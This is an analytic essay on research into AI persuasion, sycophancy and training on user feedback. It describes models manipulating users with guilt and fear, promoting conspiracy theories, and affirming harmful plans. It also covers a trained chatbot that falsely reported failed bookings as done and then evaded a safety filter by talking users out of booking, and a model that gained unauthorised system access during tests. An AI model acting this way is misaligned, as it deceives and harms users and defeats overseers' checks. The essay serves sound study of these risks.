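
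Advice given on Election Day can affect a vote even if its effect soon fades. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where they may have heard no other arguments. Some people also ask directly for advice in better-known races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor and wasn't sure how. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

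Nothing suggests that Claude was manipulating her, and she had told it what she wanted. But a slanted assistant would have been talking to someone who was willing to listen, had a specific question and would soon vote. For people like her, a one-session study is a fairly realistic test. The field experiment's 0.034 SD is a poor estimate for them because it averages over people who mostly never asked such a question.

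### Advice that people ask for

People talk to chatbots about their own problems more often than about public policy. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 23 a year about money and work. Many young adults also ask AI for advice about their mental health.

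In these conversations, users create the exposure themselves by asking about a subject, so the AI can discuss it at length without seeming odd. People also tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so the answer may influence them more than one they didn't seek, as a reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis suggests. Many also intend to act on what they hear.

The shopping experiments therefore need a smaller discount for exposure than the political ones. In both shopping experiments, a manipulative or persuasive AI shifted choices by about 33 or 34 percentage points among people who were looking for advice. Suppose the real-life effect is only 10 points, because people are more careful with their own savings, and 20% of users ask an assistant to help them choose an account in a given year. Slanted advice would then change the choice of 0.2 × 10% = 2% of all users, or 2 million people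 for a service with 100 million. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how a modest effect can matter when the topic comes up often.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A customer who loses money may find out why, and a company that steered people to bad products would risk lawsuits. When the advice is about relationships, it is harder to see who would profit from a particular answer. People who ask for advice may also mostly want support for a decision they have already made. None of the experiments described so far followed people who raised such questions on their own, so the case for a larger effect rests on the social media pilot, the shopping studies and this kind of reasoning.

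A field experiment could test this without harming anyone. Researchers could give people an assistant for eight weeks and have it favour one of two equally good free exercise programmes whenever a user asked about getting fit. Suppose 30% of users ask, and the slant changes the choice of 20% of those who do. The average effect across all users is then 6 percentage points. If half would choose each programme anyway, that is 0.12 SD, and by the 16/d² rule the study needs about 1,100 people per group. If the researchers instead randomised the assistant's answer only when someone asked, the effect would be 0.4 SD and the study would need 100 askers per group, or about 670 users in total. It would also measure how many people ask.

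## Does an AI told to persuade show what an AI does unprompted?

In most one-session studies, the AI tries to influence people because researchers told it to. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so even a perfect measurement of how well an AI persuades on request doesn't show how often it would try on its own.

Efficacy is how much an AI's attempts at influence change people. Propensity is how often it makes such attempts. Roughly:

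influence per conversation = propensity × efficacy

Suppose one chatbot changes the decisions of 30% of the people it tries to manipulate, but unprompted it tries in only one conversation in 1,000. Another changes the decisions of only 3%, but tries in one conversation in ten. The first changes 3 decisions per 10,000 conversations and the second changes 30, but a study that instructed both to manipulate would show the first changing more decisions.

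Instructions also vary in how much they specify. A scammer might tell a chatbot to frighten people into paying, which gives it a goal and a tactic. A shop might tell its chatbot only to sell more extended warranties, leaving the method to the model. An everyday assistant usually has neither kind of instruction, though it may have learned habits in training, such as agreeing with the user.

### A goal with and without tactics

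Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared an AI given a goal and tactics with one given only the goal. They ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants were randomly split into three roughly equal groups and rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100.

The control group turned over cards with short arguments that deliberately favoured one side, so the study measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one of these groups. For the other group, they specified no tactics and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

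Participants then rated their view again and faced two requests, one for a commitment and one for money. The table gives the British amounts:

| Subject | Choice | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition anonymously | Donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Invest some of a £1 bonus in the chosen strategy |
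| Health | Choose a stronger supplement with more side effects or a weaker, safer one | Consult a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. They prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the campaign groups. Afterwards, they explained everything in a video followed by a compulsory quiz. Participants believed they were spending their own bonus, but signing the anonymous petition required less of them than signing the real ones used by Hackenburg and colleagues.

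To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the AI's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the policy chats, because they had not compared the checker with human judgements on other subjects. The AI used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other people or groups.

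So Gemini sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to. But it was still trying to persuade people, and no group talked to a Gemini without that goal. The 8.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often people meet these cues in ordinary use. It is closer to what might happen if a company gave its assistant a sales target, and even then it could be too low, because a company might leave out the instruction against deception.

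Using more cues often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the AI outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the versions. On finance, the version with tactics was better at strengthening preferences people already had, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. On health, the version with tactics reversed more preferences than the goal-only version, which was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences about supplements. The list of tactics that Sabour and colleagues used made no detectable difference.

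One possible reason is that the two groups' conversations were more alike than one would expect from the per-reply rates of 30.3% and 8.8%. If each reply had an independent chance of containing a cue, 84% of five-reply chats with the first version would contain at least one (1 − 0.697^5), compared with 37% for the second (1 − 0.912^5). The real shares are probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

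Some cues may also make an AI less persuasive. People changed their views less in chats with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in chats where the AI attacked others or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The AI may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer that trained a model to use fewer of these cues could not assume the model had become less influential.

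### Differences between subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on finance, less so on public policy and least on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the supplied information. Participants in the health experiments did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

The cards may also explain some of the difference. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so a chatbot that changed people's minds equally often on every subject would have looked weakest on health. A financial or political test is still a poor substitute for a medical one, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the AI.

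Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to agree to the requests, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This is another reason not to use opinions to predict behaviour.

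Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on AI manipulation from one region may not hold in another. They may be right, but their tests are weak evidence for this because they pooled the groups within each country instead of comparing how much more effective the AI was than the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whatever they had read, the tests would show a difference between countries even if the AI had the same effect everywhere.

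The researchers list other limits. The experiments took place online and caused no real harm. They covered only text conversations between one person and one AI, so they can't show what happens when AI targets whole groups or helps a human propagandist. The researchers also didn't test companionship, romance, mental health, or highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people.

### Models that refuse

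The results of instructed tests also depend on whether the model obeys. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the researchers told a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. When they repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, it tried to promote the theory just as often, in 97% of conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points. For this request, testing the model without safeguards gave a roughly accurate estimate of the ordinary model's effect.

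In a third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by just 4.55 points. The same instruction did not make the AI noticeably less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories.

The drop came partly from lower propensity and partly from lower efficacy. In 14.8% of the conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all, and belief in those fell by an average of 14.4 points. The effect x in the other conversations must then satisfy:

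0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

This gives x = 7.8 points. The total drop was about 7.4 points. Weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of those points (from 11.9 to 7.8), and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the other 3. By this calculation, weaker arguments mattered at least as much as non-compliance, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance.

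The AI still misled people when it was required to tell the truth, because a selection of true facts can support a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in this experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 5 points.

The fourth experiment compared newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers told them to promote the theory and gave them permission to invent evidence:

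| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people ended up believing the theory less. If OpenAI had tested only a version that always obeyed, it would probably have got the direction of the product's effect wrong. For the other three models, such a test would have been a fairly good guide. How much such a test overstates the danger of a product with safeguards therefore depends on the product and on the request, since a model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories might still promote an overpriced insurance policy.

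Developers sometimes remove the safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company used a variant with reduced safety training, which was better at this than Claude Opus 5. This is a sensible way to estimate what someone could do with the model after getting round its safeguards, but it can't show how often the released model would help. Developers need to test the released model separately for that. In the tests of this kind that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations.

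Safeguards also offer little protection against the company that builds them, which could train its assistant to comply if it wanted the assistant to mislead people. The relevant test for that threat is one without safeguards.

### Experts and an assistant with a preference

An AI can influence people a great deal without using manipulative tactics. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. They evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand it or shut it down.

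The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four decisions with two defensible options each. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a hidden prompt told the agent to argue for the chosen option, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The prompt gave the agent a goal but no manipulative tactics, yet the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

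In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival (86% − 14%). That is about twice the effect in the two shopping experiments, but those compared a persuasive AI with a neutral one, while this study compared two AIs that favoured opposite options. If people with a neutral agent had split evenly, each agent would have moved them by 36 points, which is close to the shopping results.

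The effect on the final recommendation was 17 points and not statistically significant. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's preferences on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

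When justifying their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Participants' own reports of the agent's influence would therefore have badly underestimated it.

Following the agent may have been reasonable, because both options were defensible and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. They had less reason to resist than someone whose own savings are at stake. But they also switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with a view they had already stated, according to KIberblick.

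In a side test, the agent had no assigned preference but still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random picks would have produced any particular set of five about 3% of the time (1/32). This is the most relevant result for ordinary use, because it shows that an agent can have consistent preferences that nobody deliberately gave it. If most analysts in a field used the same agent and deferred to it as these participants did, many of their studies could share the same debatable choices.

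That is still a prediction, because no participants worked with the uninstructed agent. It might mention alternatives more often than the agent in the experiment did. It might also carry out its preferred analysis without comment, in which case people may not notice that it made a choice they could dispute.

### Flattery and drawn-out goodbyes

Flattery is probably the best-documented way ordinary chatbots influence people without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people giving advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or hurting someone.

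They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a flattering AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to a less flattering one. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again.

This research measured propensity and efficacy separately. The comparison of 11 models shows how often ordinary products flatter people, and the experiments show how flattery affects them. To estimate the overall effect by multiplying the two, researchers would need to know whether the flattery in the experiments was as strong as in everyday use, and how often people ask chatbots about their conflicts.

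An assistant may flatter its user more as it learns about them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of data from 38 people to test five models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed with people more when they had this information. A condensed profile of the user caused the largest increase for three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change. Most one-session studies would miss this effect because their chatbot knows nothing about the participant.

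Flattery also turns up in records of real use, where Anthropic has found cases of Claude enthusiastically confirming users' speculative theories. Models may learn to do this from users' reactions, which is the subject of "What happens when an AI is trained on the reactions of its users?"

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, can be more obviously manipulative. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. The companion responded to about 40% of them with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

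The researchers also tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. In a one-session study that measured only the extra messages, the replies would have looked like a success for the app, even though they might drive users away in the longer term.

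The researchers had not asked the apps to behave like this, but the companies may have. Outsiders usually can't see an app's hidden instructions, so they can't tell whether guilt-tripping is a deliberate feature, a side effect of training, or an exaggerated version of the affectionate character the model is playing. The cause makes no difference to users, but a regulator trying to stop the guilt-tripping would need to know it.

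### Testing an AI without instructions

Researchers could add a fourth group to a study like Google DeepMind's that uses the ordinary product, with no goal or tactics given to the AI. Participants would need to bring a real question of their own, because an assistant is unlikely to influence someone who is only discussing a policy the researchers picked. Comparing this group with the goal-only group would show how much of the AI's influence depends on being given a goal.

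Studying rare behaviour takes many more conversations, but researchers can often study propensity without recruiting anyone. If they check 30,000 transcripts and find no attempt at manipulation, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000, provided their method catches every attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It found four, including one that an earlier, narrower search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute has separately reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during its own cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5.

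Multiplying an ordinary assistant's propensity to manipulate by an instructed assistant's efficacy could still give the wrong answer, because their attempts may differ. An AI told to win an argument pushes throughout the conversation, whereas an uninstructed one might only lean slightly towards one option. For an assistant with good safeguards and no hidden goal, studies that instruct the AI to persuade very probably overstate deliberate manipulation. They don't measure flattery or unintended preferences, so a risk assessment based only on these studies in effect counts both as zero.

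Companies could measure the effects of flattery by releasing a less flattering version to a random half of their users first, then asking both halves a month later how their conflicts turned out.

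## What happens when an AI is trained on the reactions of its users?

An assistant may flatter people because earlier users liked being flattered. In user feedback training, a developer adjusts a model so that it gets better ratings, more use or other favourable user reactions. If flattery or pressure earns some of those reactions, the model will flatter and pressure people more, even though nobody asked it to. One-session studies miss this process because they test a fixed model.

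### How a small preference grows

A model's output is partly random, so it answers similar messages in different ways. Users react to these replies, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button, writing back or returning the next day. The developer then changes the model to make the well-received kinds of reply more likely, and releases the new version. Often the developer also trains a second model to predict users' reactions, and uses its predictions in place of real reactions during training.

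People like some replies for good reasons, such as a correct answer, and others for bad reasons, such as praise for a terrible plan, but a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. If the developer rewards longer conversations, a reply that makes someone feel guilty about leaving also counts as a success.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies flatter the user, and people who see a flattering reply next to an honest one prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. In each round, the developer draws replies in random pairs and trains the model to match the winners. If p is the current share of flattering replies, the share after the next round is:

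p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both replies flatter, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share of replies that flatter rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common if that behaviour is over-represented among the model's highly rated replies. Training can't amplify something the model never does, just as the formula above gives zero when p is zero. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing.

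The 85% shows why a modest preference can matter, but it is not a forecast. Real training also includes checks on flattery, such as rewards for accuracy and limits on how far the model can move from its starting point.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analyzed three large collections of human choices between AI replies. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, equally agreeable in 51.8% and less agreeable in 19.8%. So when the replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, almost the same as in the example. The figure was also 59% in a collection made by paid workers, but 52% in one designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

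Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this preference weak and point out that agreement is often appropriate because the user is right. This is evidence against the claim that human feedback always teaches models to flatter. But the preference was much stronger in some of the cases that matter most. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. In the five-country collection, it lost slightly more often than it won.

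The result evidently depends on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging. Ordinary users rating answers to their own questions are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters.

### An experiment with simulated users

The best-known experiment on where this could lead is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and trained it separately for four kinds of service:

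| Service | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | A harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and a wish for support | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, which the booking tool could not complete | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user to try it |
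| Politics | A question that revealed their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations and trained the model on the ten with the highest ratings, as thumbs-up examples, and the ten with the lowest, as thumbs-down examples. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone.

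In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this sort of reply, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated sound advice higher, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rated encouragement higher. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to behave properly with almost everyone else, because treating the two groups differently earns higher ratings than treating everyone alike.

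The model could tell the groups apart because it saw a description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users said or implied that they were gullible. That looks like a convenient hint, so the researchers tried others. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. In another, the descriptions and opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. (Half of the users were gameable in these versions.)

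An ordinary one-session study could easily miss this behaviour. Averages hide harm to a small minority, and the cue that triggers the harmful replies may also never appear if the model has no information about the participants.

### Which safeguards helped?

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, those tests had often shown no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

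The second safeguard was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before they could count as good examples. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking service, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter had explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive, but it often missed this subtler version.

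The researchers also looked at the reasoning a trained model wrote before answering. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a developer searching the reasoning for openly malicious plans would have found few.

The experiment was an early one that used small models and rather contrived situations. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky advice tended to have a good experience. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

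### A later test with 11 models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four services and trained 11 models of different sizes with simulated users, half of whom were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others.

Larger models learned to exploit gameable users less in therapy chats (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the advice and political services (0.81 and 0.72). Making the advice service's chatbot a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. Larger models seem to be better both at following a cue to be careful and at detecting that someone wants approval.

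Safety training offered some protection. Two medium-sized models without it learned to exploit therapy users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did, while medium-sized models with it showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method preserved this protection. The method compared five replies to the same message, so it could mostly reinforce only what a model already did fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead picked the ten highest-rated conversations out of 160, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of becoming a training example.

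Behaviour before training did not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, which is the most awkward finding for anyone relying on tests of a fixed model. Three models began with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups and ended far apart. Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted exploitation well in the advice service but not in therapy chats.

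These users were simulated too, and Eshuijs and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the findings would transfer to real human feedback. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. That is much milder than encouraging an addiction.

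### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

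OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which don't involve live users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that users preferred its replies to those of rival candidate versions and were more likely to return daily. Some of OpenAI's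 expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

A realistic study can mislead as badly as an artificial one if it measures the wrong outcome. The A/B test had much of what one-session studies lack, including real users asking their own questions in an ordinary setting. It still missed the problem because it measured approval, which the model had learned to win.

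Users complained almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try updates early, and block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good.

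The episode is strong evidence that a model can become more sycophantic without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Was the problem caught within days?

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April version is reassuring, but the March version it restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the company's head, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though such cases can't show what the training caused.

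The April version flattered users in a way that was unusually easy to notice. It told one user that their joke idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. A model that flattered people more skilfully, or flattered only a gullible 2% of users, would have drawn far fewer public complaints.

ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI had been using these choices to train GPT-4o for some time, according to a passage that the blogger ziyunli quotes from *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Users liked the early versions trained heavily on these choices more, but those versions did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

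The updates also make older studies harder to use. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. Findings about the January version might not apply to the April one.

### Evidence from other companies' users

Meta has published a more controlled test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the company's assistant would get a heart emoji, known as a "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, and released them to random groups of users:

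| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Its safety scores also fell. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the refusal is right.

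The "bye" column shows that the model learned an accidental pattern from training. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. Some companion apps instead pressure people to stay, which suggests that a model's habits depend a lot on which user reaction its developer rewards.

The effect on users was small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart to begin with, so a 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs, choices or wellbeing changed. Their experiment confirms that training on real reactions changes how an assistant behaves and somewhat lowers its quality, but it doesn't show manipulation.

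*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an older test that rewarded continued use more directly. It was run on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a second model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would write back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users stayed with the app. The researchers treated this as success and did not examine why people stayed, though some may have enjoyed better stories and others may have found it harder to leave.

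Good evidence from real users shows that optimising for their reactions changes a chatbot's tone and keeps people talking. The evidence that it makes models target vulnerable people still comes from simulations. Companies have the data to check whether this also happens with real users, but a published A/B test that counts hearts or messages isn't enough to tell.

### What a test for flattery can miss

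Developers who now test for flattery are less likely to repeat the April mistake, and GPT-5 seems to have been a real improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over long conversations. The simulations suggest that general tests of flattery work least well when a model misbehaves only with certain users.

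A more direct check is to send a model the same message with different user profiles and compare the replies. This needs no participants, but testers have to guess which details matter, and few would think to test a detail like the user's favourite colour. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations from training, which only the developer can do.

Developers could also have people discuss their own decisions with an uninstructed model, using a version from either before or after training on user feedback. Independent experts would then judge whether each person made a clearly bad choice. If the training raised the share of people who did so from 10% to 15%, the difference would be about 0.15 SD, and by the 16/d² rule the study would need roughly 700 people per group.

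A company that removed user ratings from training would still be optimising for reactions if it released whichever version its users liked best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later said it had taken account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). Warmth isn't manipulation, and many users want it, but choosing versions by popularity repeats the feedback loop of training on user ratings, with whole models selected instead of single replies.

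## Can short studies say anything about long-horizon or more capable systems?

Long-horizon optimisation means training or tuning a system for outcomes that appear only after many interactions. For example, a company might keep whichever version of its assistant retains the most users over three months. No one-session study measures that outcome, and short studies reveal little about this kind of optimisation. They reveal more about future models, though less than a simple trend line suggests.

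### Steps too small to notice

Suppose an assistant can add a remark to its replies that makes people slightly more reliant on it, such as a hint that their friends wouldn't understand. Each remark annoys people slightly, lowering satisfaction by 1 point that day, but increases use by the equivalent of 0.05 points on every later day. If the developer scores the assistant over a week, a remark gains at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points, less than the 1 point it loses. Over 90 days, it can gain up to 89 × 0.05 = 4.45 points, so training favours it.

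A laboratory study would almost certainly miss an effect that small, but a big company's tests might detect it. The smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 4/√n SD by the 16/d² rule, where n is the number of people per group. That is about 0.13 SD with 1,000 people per group and 0.004 SD with a million.

An optimiser can work with unreliable results, as long as it picks the better version more often than the worse one. If the true gap between two versions is 0.001 SD, a test with a million people per group picks the better one 76% of the time, but a test with 1,000 per group does so only 51% of the time.

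Small effects can also add up over many product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) says that online platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If 15 of the resulting changes each made users 0.004 SD more dependent, the total would be 0.06 SD, which a study with 1,000 people per group would miss about three times in four.

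Most changes that keep people coming back are presumably real improvements. A company with a million users could also detect a small rise in dependence, if it chose to measure it.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

A news app scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning its users' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning program will find the second method.

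The researchers began with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next round. A program trained only on the current round's score should always defect, and ordinary training produced programs that always defected. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Large groups of programs often learned to cooperate, even though each program was still trained only on the current round's score. A company that trains its model on single replies, but keeps the versions that do best over months, adds a similar layer of selection.

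In a simulated news service, the same selection improved predictions faster and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find this strategy. But by design, seeing an article in the simulation always increased a user's interest in its topic.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders with short and long horizons, again using simulated users. They scored each one on engagement, and also on how much users would have valued its recommendations if their tastes had never changed:

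| Recommender trained for | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

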